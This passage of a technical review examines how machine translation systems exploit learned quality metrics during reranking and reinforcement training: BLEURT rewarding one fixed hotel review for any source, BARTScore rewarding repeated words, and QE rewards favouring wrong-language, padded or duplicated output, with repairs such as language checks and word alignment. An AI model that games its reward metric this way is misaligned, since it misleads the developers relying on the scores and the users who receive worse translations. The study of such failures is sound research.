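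Human ratings of very large pools exist for one language pair, English–Japanese. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, used CometKiwi-22 to rerank up to 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Four bilingual annotators gave ESA ratings from 0 to 100 for 50 segments per model. A human reference translation scored 73.5.

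| Model size | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The gains are real and mostly shrink as the models improve, which fits Kovacs and colleagues' explanation of their own results. But the baseline is a single random sample, not a greedy translation. Random sampling introduces errors, and part of the gain from reranking comes from removing them. For the largest model, a five-point gain over a random sample is compatible with no gain over greedy decoding.

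The mix of candidates in the pool also affects which errors get through. *Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of producing 30 candidates with Qwen3-32B. The model either translated the source independently each time or saw its earlier attempts and was asked to translate again for a better version. A larger version of CometKiwi then chose the best candidate from each pool.

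Annotators in five languages found the repeatedly revised translations more fluent and better in style on average, but less accurate than the independently sampled ones. Both kinds of selection used the same metric, so the difference came from the candidates. Wu and colleagues suggest that the source gradually loses influence as the model revises its own text. CometKiwi compares every candidate with the source, but selecting with it didn't make up for this loss of influence. The selected revisions were still more accurate than the model's first attempt.

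QE reranking shows signs of overoptimization at large sample sizes. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that saves computing time by generating candidates eight at a time and stopping when the best score has settled. With the translation model Hy-MT2 on the WMT24 test data, the fastest setting reached a CometKiwi score of 0.829. Using all 512 candidates raised it to 0.837, while chrF++ fell from 48.8 to 47.7 and the average GEMBA-MQM score, this time with Gemma 4 as its language model, fell from −2.03 to −2.37.

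The fall in chrF++ would be weak evidence by itself, because in the 2021 study MBR decoding with BLEURT lowered overlap scores while raters preferred the result. The language model's score is more informative because it comes from a different kind of metric. It fell with more candidates for two of the three translation models on the WMT24 data, but for only one of them on the WMT25 data. In MBR decoding with COMET-22, using all 512 candidates hardly changed these scores for the two models specialized in translation, as one would expect if comparison with the other samples protects against anomalous outputs.

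The clearest failure is in translation from English to Icelandic, a low-resource language. Most of the Qwen2.5 models translated into it poorly. As Tan and colleagues increased the number of samples, all the neural metrics rose steadily, while BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest. The selected translations increasingly mixed Icelandic with other languages, such as Chinese.

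For one sentence about the oversight of prisons, the selected translation was nonsense that looked like Icelandic until the number of samples passed 64, and its CometKiwi score rose only from 0.30 to 0.36 as the number grew to 64. With 256 samples, part of the selected translation was in Chinese, and the score was 0.41. With 1,024 samples, everything after the first two letters was fluent Chinese, and the score rose to 0.80.

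The wrong-language tests in the previous section documented CometKiwi's blind spot for the target language. Here, that blind spot determined which output a user would get. The number of samples mattered because a system rarely answers in the wrong language. If it did so once in 500 samples, a pool of 16 would contain such an output 3% of the time, a pool of 256 about 40%, and a pool of 1,024 about 87%. A developer who tested reranking with 16 samples would probably have missed the problem.

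The metric was partly right, because the Chinese text conveys the meaning of the source while the Icelandic-looking text is meaningless. Selection favors wrong-language output most when the system handles the correct language badly. An ensemble of neural metrics might not have helped, since all the neural metrics in the study shared the weakness. A language identification filter would have excluded the Chinese text before any metric scored it.

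## What happens when a system is trained on reference-based metrics

Reranking could pick Chinese over Icelandic only because the system sometimes sampled Chinese, but training changes what the system samples. In one experiment, a system that had translated English news into German ended up writing hotel reviews instead.

### Minimum risk training

Ordinary training raises the probability of the human translation word by word. Minimum risk training (MRT) lets the system produce its own translations and uses a metric to score them. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought it from older statistical systems to neural ones. The quantity to minimize is the expected loss, or risk:

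$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{s}\;\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}(x_s)}P_\theta(y\mid x_s)\,\Delta(y,y_s).$$

Here $y_s$ is the human translation of source sentence $x_s$, $\mathcal{Y}(x_s)$ is the set of all possible translations, and the loss $\Delta$ is usually the negative of the metric's score.

Nobody can sum over all possible translations. Shen and colleagues therefore used a small set of candidates $S$, consisting of the human translation and up to 100 samples, and rescaled the probabilities to sum to one within it:

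$$Q(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'\in S}P_\theta(y'\mid x)^\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ controls how sharply $Q$ favours the most probable candidates. In their example, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A system that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83.

Differentiating the approximate risk $\tilde{\mathcal{R}}$ for one sentence shows which candidates gain:

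$$\frac{\partial\tilde{\mathcal{R}}}{\partial\log P_\theta(y\mid x)}=\alpha\,Q(y\mid x)\left(\Delta(y)-\tilde{\mathcal{R}}\right).$$

Training raises a candidate's probability if its loss is below the average for that sentence and lowers it if its loss is above the average. The objective has no KL penalty, so nothing in it keeps the system near its starting point.

MRT also narrows the gap between training and use because the system learns from its own output. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) therefore studied MRT as a possible remedy for hallucination.

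### Six metrics as rewards

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used MRT to compare metrics. They trained ordinary systems to translate between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They then fine-tuned each system on one metric at a time, using 12 beam search candidates per sentence. The metrics were BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, a neural metric which they used both with and without the source text. From each run they kept the checkpoint that scored highest on the metric used in training, as a developer who trusted that metric would.

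The table shows how the scores changed for English–German. A fall of more than 100% means that the score became negative.

| Metric used for training | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +5% | +4% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% | −397% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% | −423% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% | +11% |
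| UniTE without source | −32% | −12% | −0.4% | +3% | +19% |
| UniTE with source | −39% | −15% | −2% | −4% | +22% |

Training on BLEU changed nothing, presumably because Yan and colleagues had already chosen the starting checkpoint by its BLEU score. Training on BERTScore also stopped raising that score within 100 steps, while training on BLEURT or BARTScore ruined the system's translations.

### A hotel review for every source

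The system trained on BLEURT gave the same German text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a version that differed only in one capital letter for another 386. Together these make up 36% of the output. The text says, roughly, that the hotel's location was basically excellent and its staff largely obliging, then repeats this in other words. It includes the nonsense word "hilfehilfsbereit", something like "helphelpful".

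The remaining output was repetitive too. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of the output, which is highest when every sentence is different. The human translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences. The system's output had 6.58 bits, about the same as if it had repeated 96 different sentences equally often.

BLEURT scores the review highly against almost anything:

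| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel review |
|---|---|
| "a" | 0.897 |
| "123" | 0.869 |
| "May the sunshine always be with you." | 0.834 |

According to the metric's documentation from Google Research, a score of 0 indicates random output and 1 a perfect translation. The review is therefore a universal translation. (Some general reward models have a similar weakness for fixed texts.)

The review also outscored the system's earlier translations. If the trained system averaged about 0.85, in line with these examples, a rise of 15% puts the starting average near 0.74. The review would then beat a typical translation by about 0.1 for every source sentence. Every update would push the system in the same direction, and it could score well without using the source.

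### Why BLEURT rewarded the review

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel theme to the training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews, and phrases such as "The room was clean and comfortable" recur often. Frequent sentences are easy for a system to produce even when they are unrelated to the source, so they can appear among the candidates. The exact text with its nonsense word is unlikely to occur in the corpus, so the system probably reached it in stages, starting from ordinary hotel phrases.

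This explains how training led to the review, but not why BLEURT scored it so highly. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT learned not to penalize such sentences from its own training data, which partly comes from the same kind of corpus. Their results for other language pairs suggest that there were other causes too. The table shows the results of training on BLEURT in each translation direction.

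| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Steps to highest BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% | 5,750 |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −97% | −349% | 3,500 |
| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −51% | −8% | 1,400 |
| German–English | +0.4% | −1% | +3% | 100 |
| Chinese–English | +1.7% | −7% | +12% | 550 |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −4% | +1% | 250 |

The German–English system did not collapse, although it learned from the same sentence pairs as the English–German one and so had seen the same hotel reviews in English. BLEURT peaked after 100 steps, and the other metrics hardly moved. This suggests that frequent sentences are not enough to cause a collapse.

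A more likely explanation is that BLEURT is weaker in languages other than English. Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021) describe the model behind this version, BLEURT-20, in *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*. They report that the human ratings covered 12 languages but were "heavily skewed towards English". German, Chinese and Finnish were among the 12 but had fewer ratings than English. Nobody has tested this explanation, for example by retraining BLEURT with more German ratings and repeating the run.

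BLEURT's design may have contributed. It encodes the output and the reference together as one vector $v$, and a linear layer turns this into the score $Wv+b$. The score has no upper limit and doesn't require the two texts to match. An output that moves $v$ far enough in the right direction gets a high score with any reference.

Training on ratings does little to prevent this, because the rated translations come from working systems, which seldom produce a fluent sentence on an unrelated topic. Google also added artificial bad examples, but these were random strings of tokens. They teach the metric to recognize gibberish, and most of the hotel review is not gibberish. Google Research notes that the ratings correlate strongly with fluency and that the artificial noise further blurred the distinction between fluency and accuracy.

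### How BARTScore failed

The German–English system trained on BARTScore produced "Mallorca!" over and over. Its two most common outputs contained only that word and accounted for 278 of the 3,003 test sentences.

BARTScore uses the probability that BART, a pretrained language model, assigns to one text given another. It isn't trained on human ratings. Repetition can raise the score because a language model assigns a high probability to a word that has already occurred several times in a row. Suppose the first "Mallorca!" has a log-probability of −8 and each of 19 repetitions has −0.1. The average is about −0.5, which is higher than for a real translation whose words average −1.5. Yan and colleagues also attribute the failure to the metric's design, since a score based on generation probability favours text that is easy to generate.

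Another version of the metric measures only how probable the reference is given the output. A system trained on this version learned universal suffixes, pieces of text that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score. Extra content need not lower the score as long as the output contains enough to predict the reference. The invented content was an error that the metric failed to detect, and the system produced it anyway.

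Training on BARTScore led to collapse in five of the six translation directions, all except Finnish–English. But Yan and colleagues computed BARTScore from the source text, without a reference, for the three directions out of English. Only the other three runs used a reference, and two of them collapsed.

### COMET and UniTE

Neither COMET nor UniTE caused a collapse in any translation direction. COMET uses the source, but a metric doesn't need it to avoid this failure, because UniTE avoided it even without the source. That version of UniTE takes the same two texts as input as BLEURT and was also trained on human ratings, so training on ratings doesn't cause the failure by itself. COMET and UniTE build on XLM-RoBERTa, while BLEURT builds on a relative of BERT, and their training data also differ. The experiments can't separate these factors or rule out that COMET has universal translations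 that the system never found with 12 beam search candidates.

BLEU still fell in every direction, by 3–15% when the reward was COMET and by 6–39% when it was UniTE. Yan and colleagues suggest that the systems learned to convey the reference's meaning in different words. This is plausible for the systems trained on COMET, since their BLEURT scores rose slightly in all six directions. Their UniTE scores also rose, but that is weaker evidence, because Yan and colleagues found that metrics sharing a pretrained model tend to move together.

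Training on the version of UniTE that includes the source lowered BLEURT scores in five of six directions. For English–German, it also lowered the COMET score while raising the UniTE score by 22%. This looks more like mild overoptimization than harmless rewording.

All of this evidence comes from automatic metrics, and Yan and colleagues warn that their method can't reveal weaknesses the metrics share. COMET's weak penalty for wrong numbers and names is probably one of them. The study didn't count such errors, so a system trained on COMET could have made more of them without this showing in the results.

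### Word-level constraints and mixed metrics

Yan and colleagues tried two repairs on the English–German system. One mixes MRT with the ordinary training loss, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the human translation:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}.$$

The second term, the NLL, penalizes the system for giving low probability to the words of each human translation. If the probability of each word fell from 0.3 before MRT to 0.001 once the system wrote only hotel reviews, the NLL would rise by 5.7 per word. At $\lambda=0.6$ this would add 2.3 to the total loss, while a BLEURT gain of 0.1 would subtract only 0.06. The best results came with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore stayed level and the metrics trained on ratings rose.

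The other repair combines BLEURT with a second metric. Adding BERTScore, which compares individual words, kept BLEU almost steady and raised COMET and UniTE. Adding COMET also worked, raising COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%, or 7 points on a 100-point scale. The COMET score rose slightly more than when COMET was the only reward. With either combination, the entropy of the output returned to 11.55 bits.

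Combining BLEURT with COMET works even though both metrics give one score per sentence, so the constraint doesn't have to work at the word level. The second metric only has to score the universal translation badly. COMET's gain of 7 points, or 14.5%, implies that it started at about 0.48, so its 435% fall in the collapsed run was a loss of about 2.1, which far outweighs BLEURT's gain of roughly 0.1.

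Both repairs stopped the collapse, but entropy doesn't measure whether the translations were accurate. A system could get every date wrong and still produce 3,003 different sentences. Yan and colleagues had no human ratings of the repaired systems, and the COMET scores were not fully independent because COMET was also used in training.

Later researchers have built similar constraints into the reward itself. *RIVAL* (2025) describes MT-R1-Zero, which combines fixed rules with a metric, and another method that uses xCOMET to set each token's reward by the severity of the error.

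### The 2021 study that found no collapse

In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) used BLEURT to train systems that translated German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. Beam search produced ten candidate translations, and the training loss raised the probability of the one BLEURT scored highest relative to the one it scored lowest. They concluded that the gains were meaningful.

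| Direction | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.2 | 28.9 |
| Romanian–English | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.1 | 34.2 |
| Russian–English | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.2 | 33.1 |
| Japanese–English | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.8 | 20.8 |

Crowd workers compared translations from before and after this training. Three workers judged each item, and there were 50 items for each of three language pairs. Most of them judged against the human translation, since they didn't need to know the source language. The BLEURT-trained system won 24% of items and lost 22% on adequacy, which is how well a translation conveys the meaning. It won and lost equally often on fluency. It won 23% and lost 17% on coverage, which is how little a translation leaves out.

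According to the abstract, training on BLEURT improved adequacy and coverage, but these figures support that only weakly. With at most 150 items, the differences amount to about three items for adequacy and about nine for coverage, and either could easily be due to chance. For Japanese–English, where BLEU fell furthest, the BLEURT-trained system lost on adequacy slightly more often than it won. The results do show that the systems hadn't collapsed, since a hotel review in place of a translation would have lost nearly every comparison.

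Shu and colleagues also checked 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. A drop in BLEU alone is therefore poor evidence of damage, which supports the charitable reading of the COMET results above. They did note as a risk that changing a single surname in a translation could change the BLEURT score considerably.

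The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. All the 2021 systems translated into English, and the 2023 runs into English were stable too. Shu and colleagues used an earlier BLEURT, trained and tested only on English (*BLEURT*, 2020), so they couldn't have seen the failure in German or Chinese.

Their training method may also have been safer. Its loss drops to zero once the best candidate is far enough ahead of the worst, while MRT keeps rewarding the concentration of probability on the highest scorer. But Yan and colleagues used MRT in both directions and saw a collapse in only one, so the method can't fully explain the difference.

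### Why planted errors gave no warning

BLEURT-20 had passed a test for this kind of failure. *DEMETR* replaces about 1,000 translations with unrelated sentences, and in other sets it shuffles the words or replaces the translation with a single full stop. BLEURT-20, BARTScore and COMET scored every altered version below the real translation.

Language is part of the explanation, because every translation in *DEMETR* is in English. But BARTScore also passed with a perfect score, and it still failed when Yan and colleagues trained German-to-English and Chinese-to-English systems on it.

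The larger problem is that the test takes its unrelated sentences from a test set. These are typical sentences, which do score low, but the test can't rule out the high-scoring exceptions that training searches for. Zero failures in 1,000 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. By the time BLEURT peaked, the English–German run had scored more than 100 million candidates, and each update had made the better-scoring ones more common.

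A pairwise test could have caught the hotel review only if someone had included it, and nobody would have thought to, because it isn't a known translation error like a wrong number, a missing phrase or a copied source. Pairwise tests did reveal a related weakness, which is that several metrics score fluent invented content too generously. From that, someone might have predicted that training could reward invented content, but not that the system would produce the same hotel review for a third of the test set.

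### Metrics from 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with metrics from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether MetricX-25, for instance, has universal translations. It shares its basic design with BLEURT, but COMET and UniTE do too, so that similarity is not enough to conclude that it has them.

Developers now often use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) instead of MRT. Like MRT, GRPO samples several outputs per source and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it would reinforce a universal translation in much the same way. *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used GRPO with BLEU and chrF as rewards. Training on BLEU didn't give the largest gain in COMET, a result the paper calls reward overfitting, but there was no collapse.

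*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trains a model to rewrite source texts so that they are harder to translate, rewarding it when predicted or measured translation quality is low. Training against Sentinel, which predicts difficulty, produced the lowest Sentinel scores, but the translations scored slightly better than before under COMET. The rewriter had learned to lower Sentinel scores without making the texts harder to translate.

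*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) removes the human reference and rewards each sample for its similarity to the system's other samples. Its best version reached an average COMET score of 0.748, against 0.711 for MBR decoding. These scores show no sign of collapse, but the reward does little to prevent it. Unless the similarity measure also uses the source, a system that produces one universal translation for every source would receive the highest possible reward, because all its samples would be identical.

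The closest recent work, *Mending the Holes* (2026), documents weaknesses in MetricX that lead to reward exploitation during reinforcement learning. However, it uses MetricX for quality estimation, which scores translations without references.

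## What happens when a system is trained on reference-free metrics

A developer can train a system on untranslated text by using a QE metric as the reward. But the metric's input doesn't indicate how long a correct translation is or which language it should be in, and systems trained this way have produced translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language.

### Training on the best of eight samples

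The simplest training method is RAFT, described in the section on missed errors. In each round, He and colleagues had the system translate each sentence eight times, then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring translation. Only the order of the scores matters, so a faulty translation that ranks first becomes a training example whether it wins by a thousandth of a point or by three points.

They tried this in 12 settings, combining three QE metrics, two systems and two groups of languages. The metrics were COMET-QE-DA and COMET-QE-MQM, two older QE versions of COMET trained on different kinds of ratings, and UniTE-MUP, a version of UniTE used without references. The systems were LLaMA-2-7B, a language model trained mainly on English, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a translation model for 200 languages. The high-resource group paired English with Chinese and German, and the low-resource group paired Ukrainian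 with English and Czech.

COMET-QE-DA scored two faulty translations of a Chinese heading above the correct one. The correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", got 2.84. A version that went on to list five rules, such as never drinking alone, got 5.60, and a German translation got 4.58, although the target language was English. The list of rules, which He and colleagues class as a length error, is also fluent invented content, which several neural metrics scored too highly in the pairwise tests.

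Both kinds of error could stay uncommon through the early and middle rounds and then surge, in line with the earlier calculation.

### Where the training failed

The table shows how much the BLEURT score changed compared with the system before RAFT. In each cell, the first number is for plain RAFT and the second is for RAFT+, a version with penalties described below.

| System and languages | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
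|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, high-resource | +2.1 / +2.7 | +2.9 / +3.3 | +1.8 / +2.5 |
| LLaMA-2, low-resource | +11.0 / +10.9 | +2.9 / +6.2 | +10.0 / +10.4 |
| NLLB, high-resource | +0.5 / +1.9 | +7.7 / +8.2 | −0.2 / −0.7 |
| NLLB, low-resource | −18.0 / +6.6 | −7.5 / +6.2 | −19.2 / +6.4 |

All three severe failures are in the last row. The same metrics that ruined NLLB's low-resource translations improved LLaMA-2's on the same languages, so the outcome depends on the starting system as well as the metric's weaknesses. One possible reason is that a model built for 200 languages is more likely to output the wrong one, but He and colleagues didn't test this. The reward and BLEURT diverged more often than the table shows, because the researchers chose each run's checkpoint by its results on development data. With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, BLEURT declined at some point in three of the four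 settings.

The run that lost 18 points of BLEURT gained 2.4 points of COMET-22, the reference-based metric. He and colleagues inspected the output and found severe wrong-language errors. The figures for the four directions show how COMET could rise:

| Direction | COMET before | COMET after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 83.1 | 85.2 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Ukrainian–English | 71.1 | 64.7 | 62.7 | 33.2 |
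| Ukrainian–Czech | 73.2 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 29.7 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 43.4 | 30.1 |

COMET fell in two of the three damaged directions, but its average rose because of a 16.5-point gain in Czech–Ukrainian, where BLEURT fell by 13. In all three directions, chrF ended at about 10, roughly as expected if much of the output was in the wrong alphabet. He et al. suggest that COMET shares the weakness of its QE versions. This fits the planted-error tests, where COMET-22 penalized output in a related language only slightly. A developer who trained on one version of COMET and evaluated with another would have recorded this run as a modest success.

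He et al. also tried minimum risk training with a QE reward, and the reward again rose while translation quality fell, so RAFT itself wasn't the cause.

### Penalties for length and language

RAFT+ disqualifies a candidate by subtracting an infinite penalty from its score if a language identifier finds the wrong language or if the candidate is too long or too short for its source. The permitted range of length ratios covers the most common half of the human translations used in the system's earlier training.

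That limit is strict enough that it would also reject about half of those human translations. The system needs only one acceptable candidate in eight, so this does less harm than the rejection rate suggests. But the limit catches invented content only when it noticeably changes the length. It rejects a translation with five added rules but accepts one that replaces a true detail with a false one of the same length.

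RAFT+ turned all three severe failures into gains of more than 6 points, and it beat plain RAFT in 10 of the 12 settings. One exception was NLLB on high-resource languages with UniTE-MUP, where both versions slightly lowered BLEURT. He et al. suspect that this system was exploiting errors unrelated to length or language. They also warn that hallucinations are hard to detect and that language identifiers are unreliable for very low-resource languages.

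Professional translators then compared LLaMA-2's translations before and after RAFT+. They rated the trained system at least as good in 92.5% of English–Chinese cases and 87.3% of Chinese–English cases. These figures include ties, so they mainly show that training seldom made a translation worse. The ratings confirm that the QE reward helped, but they can't show how much the penalties contributed, because the translators didn't judge plain RAFT or the low-resource languages.

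The method also needed little data. In the low-resource setting, RAFT+ used about 10,000 untranslated sentences and outperformed further training on up to 3 million sentence pairs collected from the web. Results like this explain why developers kept using QE rewards despite the failures.

### How GRPO differs

Most later studies use GRPO, which reinforces translations that score above their group's average and suppresses the rest. If the $G$ translations of a source sentence, often eight, score $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the *advantage* of each one is

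$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every translation in the group thus affects the update, whereas RAFT discards the seven losers and learns only from the winner. With $\rho_k$ as the ratio of a translation's new probability to its old one, the objective for one group is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\min\left(\rho_kA_k,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_k,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_k\right)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}.$$

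The clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$, usually 0.2, in one update. This slows an exploit but doesn't stop it. If each update raised an output's probability by 20%, 38 updates would take it from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small lead as much weight as a large one. If seven of eight translations have the same score and the eighth, a faulty one, scores higher, its advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, whether it leads by 0.1 points or by 10. Real scores vary more than this, so the advantage depends on the size of the lead relative to the usual spread within a group. When a system's translations all score about the same, even a slightly higher score for a faulty translation can dominate the update.

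The last term is the KL penalty, which developers often set very low. *Mending the Holes* uses $\beta=0.01$. By the odds formula, if an error scores one standard deviation above a correct translation, its odds would be multiplied by roughly $e^{100}$ at the optimum, so a penalty this small hardly limits where long training can lead. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) sets $\beta$ to zero.

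### Degenerate outputs with good scores

*Mending the Holes* used MetricX-24 without references to train systems for low-resource languages. The systems produced several kinds of degenerate output during training. The table gives the scores of four outputs for one English sentence about USA Gymnastics that the system should have translated into Chinese. The MetricX scores are negated here, so 0 is perfect and −25 is the worst possible.

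| Output | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese translation, repeated | 89.97 | −2.91 |
| A Korean translation | 97.90 | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase of the source | 99.19 | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with added content | 81.06 | −2.05 |

(The xCOMET score for the paraphrase appears in the paper with a minus sign, but xCOMET doesn't give negative scores, so this is presumably a stray dash.)

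A single major error is worth about five points on MetricX's scale, so all four scores correspond to translations with a few minor errors. The example includes no score for a correct translation, so it shows that MetricX missed these errors but not that it rewarded them. Other examples are more extreme. For another sentence to be translated into Chinese, an English paraphrase scored −0.66. For a French sentence to be translated into German, an Italian translation scored −0.35 and a French paraphrase −0.37, so a correct translation could score only slightly better.

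The repeated translation exploits the metric's input format. MetricX and xCOMET can each work with or without a reference, and in both cases they receive the texts joined into one input. If a system writes its translation twice, the metric can treat the second copy as a reference that the translation matches perfectly. Every output had this form in a preliminary run with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but this didn't occur with the larger models. Like BLEURT's hotel review, this exploit would have escaped a normal challenge set, although someone who knew the metric's input format could have thought of it.

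### From 8% to 92% in the wrong language

The main experiments started from LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a language model adapted to translate between about 100 languages. The training data covered 1,016 translation directions, with 250 source sentences for each. The researchers chose directions that the starting models translated poorly but not hopelessly. Tan and colleagues' reranking picked Chinese over broken Icelandic under similar conditions.

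The first two columns of the table cover all test directions, and the rest cover translation out of seven representative languages. spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words. The xCOMET scores use references, and any output in the wrong language gets the lowest possible score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
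| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| Full reward with word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

Training on MetricX alone ruined the system's translations. The wrong-language figure includes copies and paraphrases of the source, since these are not in the target language, and *Mending the Holes* describes models that ended up repeating their input. Before training, 7.7% of outputs were in the wrong language. If these were spread evenly, about 47% of groups of eight would contain at least one, so GRPO could reinforce the error from the first update.

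The language check uses GlotLID, which identifies more than 1,600 languages, and gives any output in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25. This solved the language problem. A similar check worked in *MO-GRPO* (2025), where 68.7% of a Llama model's English–Chinese translations weren't in Chinese after GRPO training on a reward called TRank. A heavy penalty for non-Chinese output reduced this to 1.2%.

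But with the language check alone, spBLEU remained below its starting value. *Mending the Holes* attributes this to added content. The average output length fell only from 83 tokens to 79, compared with 62 for human translations. Training on MetricX may have done little to correct a fault the system already had, as the odds formula predicts for an error the metric misses. But a few very long outputs could produce the same average as padding in most outputs, and a shift from the first to the second could explain why spBLEU fell.

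### How word alignment closed one gap and opened another

To penalize added and missing content, the full reward, called WALAR, checks whether the words of the source and the translation correspond. A multilingual model, BGE-M3, turns each word into a vector, and two words count as aligned if each is sufficiently similar to the other. With $a$ aligned pairs, $m$ source words and $n$ words in the translation, precision is $a/n$ and recall is $a/m$. The alignment score is their F1:

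$$r_{\text{align}}=\frac{2\cdot\frac{a}{n}\cdot\frac{a}{m}}{\frac{a}{n}+\frac{a}{m}}=\frac{2a}{m+n}.$$

For an output in the right language, the total reward is the MetricX score plus $20\,r_{\text{align}}$. If a ten-word source has a ten-word translation in which every word aligns, the alignment part contributes 20 points. Adding ten invented words lowers it to 13.3, a loss larger than MetricX's usual penalty for a major error. A single invented word lowers it by about 1 point, and so does dropping a "not", if it was a separate word with its own counterpart. A wrong year might not lower it at all, because the right year would probably still be its closest match in the sentence, so the two would align. WALAR therefore protects well against padding but only weakly against small changes of meaning.

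Word alignment also introduced a new exploit. A word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself, so a system can raise its alignment score by leaving source words untranslated. MetricX doesn't penalize the untranslated words, and GlotLID, which classifies the text as a whole, often accepted outputs that were mostly in the right language. In preliminary experiments, systems learned to mix languages in their translations.

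To fix this, WALAR uses a second tool, MaskLID, to find the parts of a text that are in another language. It masks those parts before computing the alignment score, so copied words no longer add to the score. *Mending the Holes* doesn't report how common mixed output was before or after this change. Word alignment can't distinguish a copied surname, which may be correct, from a copied verb, which isn't.

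Choosing the weight of the alignment score shows how hard such repairs are to evaluate. As the weight rose from 0 to 20, average spBLEU on the validation data rose from 12.9 to 19.7, while MetricX fell from −4.38 to −5.27 and xCOMET from 73.6 to 72.5. A developer who trusted MetricX would have left out word alignment. The researchers relied on spBLEU because training had optimized a neural metric, which might have inflated the MetricX and xCOMET scores. At a weight of 25, all three scores got worse.

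### Did people prefer the result?

On the full test set, WALAR raised LLaMAX's average spBLEU from 17.3 to 19.5. The average rating of its translations by Gemini 3 Flash, which judged them using references, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. spBLEU rose less for two other models, by 0.5 for Qwen3-8B and 1.0 for TranslateGemma-4B.

Native speakers also compared LLaMAX's translations before and after training, without knowing which was which.

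| Direction | Trained system better | Equal | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani–Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English–Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

This is good evidence that the repaired reward improved translation in these two directions. The comparison was with the untrained system, so it can't separate the effects of word alignment and the language check.

*Mending the Holes* also compared GRPO with a method close to a single round of RAFT, using the same reward. The system translated each sentence 32 times and was then fine-tuned on the highest-scoring translations. Average spBLEU rose to 18.8, a gain about two thirds as large as GRPO's. This kind of fine-tuning is a weaker form of optimization here, which could be an advantage when the reward is flawed.

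### Retraining the reward model along the way

WALAR's repairs depended on someone reading the outputs and identifying the exploits. *RIVAL* instead updates the reward model as the translation system changes. It aims to translate colloquial Chinese subtitles into English. *RIVAL* first trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations over those of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO.

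The reward model distinguished the two with 99.5% accuracy, but training against it taught the system to add content with no basis in the source. The reward rose steadily, while in GPT-4o's judgments the system first caught up with the strong translations and then fell behind again. Its translations weren't noticeably abnormal in length, so a length penalty like the one in RAFT+ would probably have missed the problem.

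The high accuracy was misleading because all the weak translations came from the untrained system. Once training had changed the system's output, the reward model was judging a kind of text it had never seen. RIVAL therefore alternates between two steps. The reward model $r$ learns to widen the score gap between the strong translations and the system's latest ones, and the system $\pi$ then learns to narrow it:

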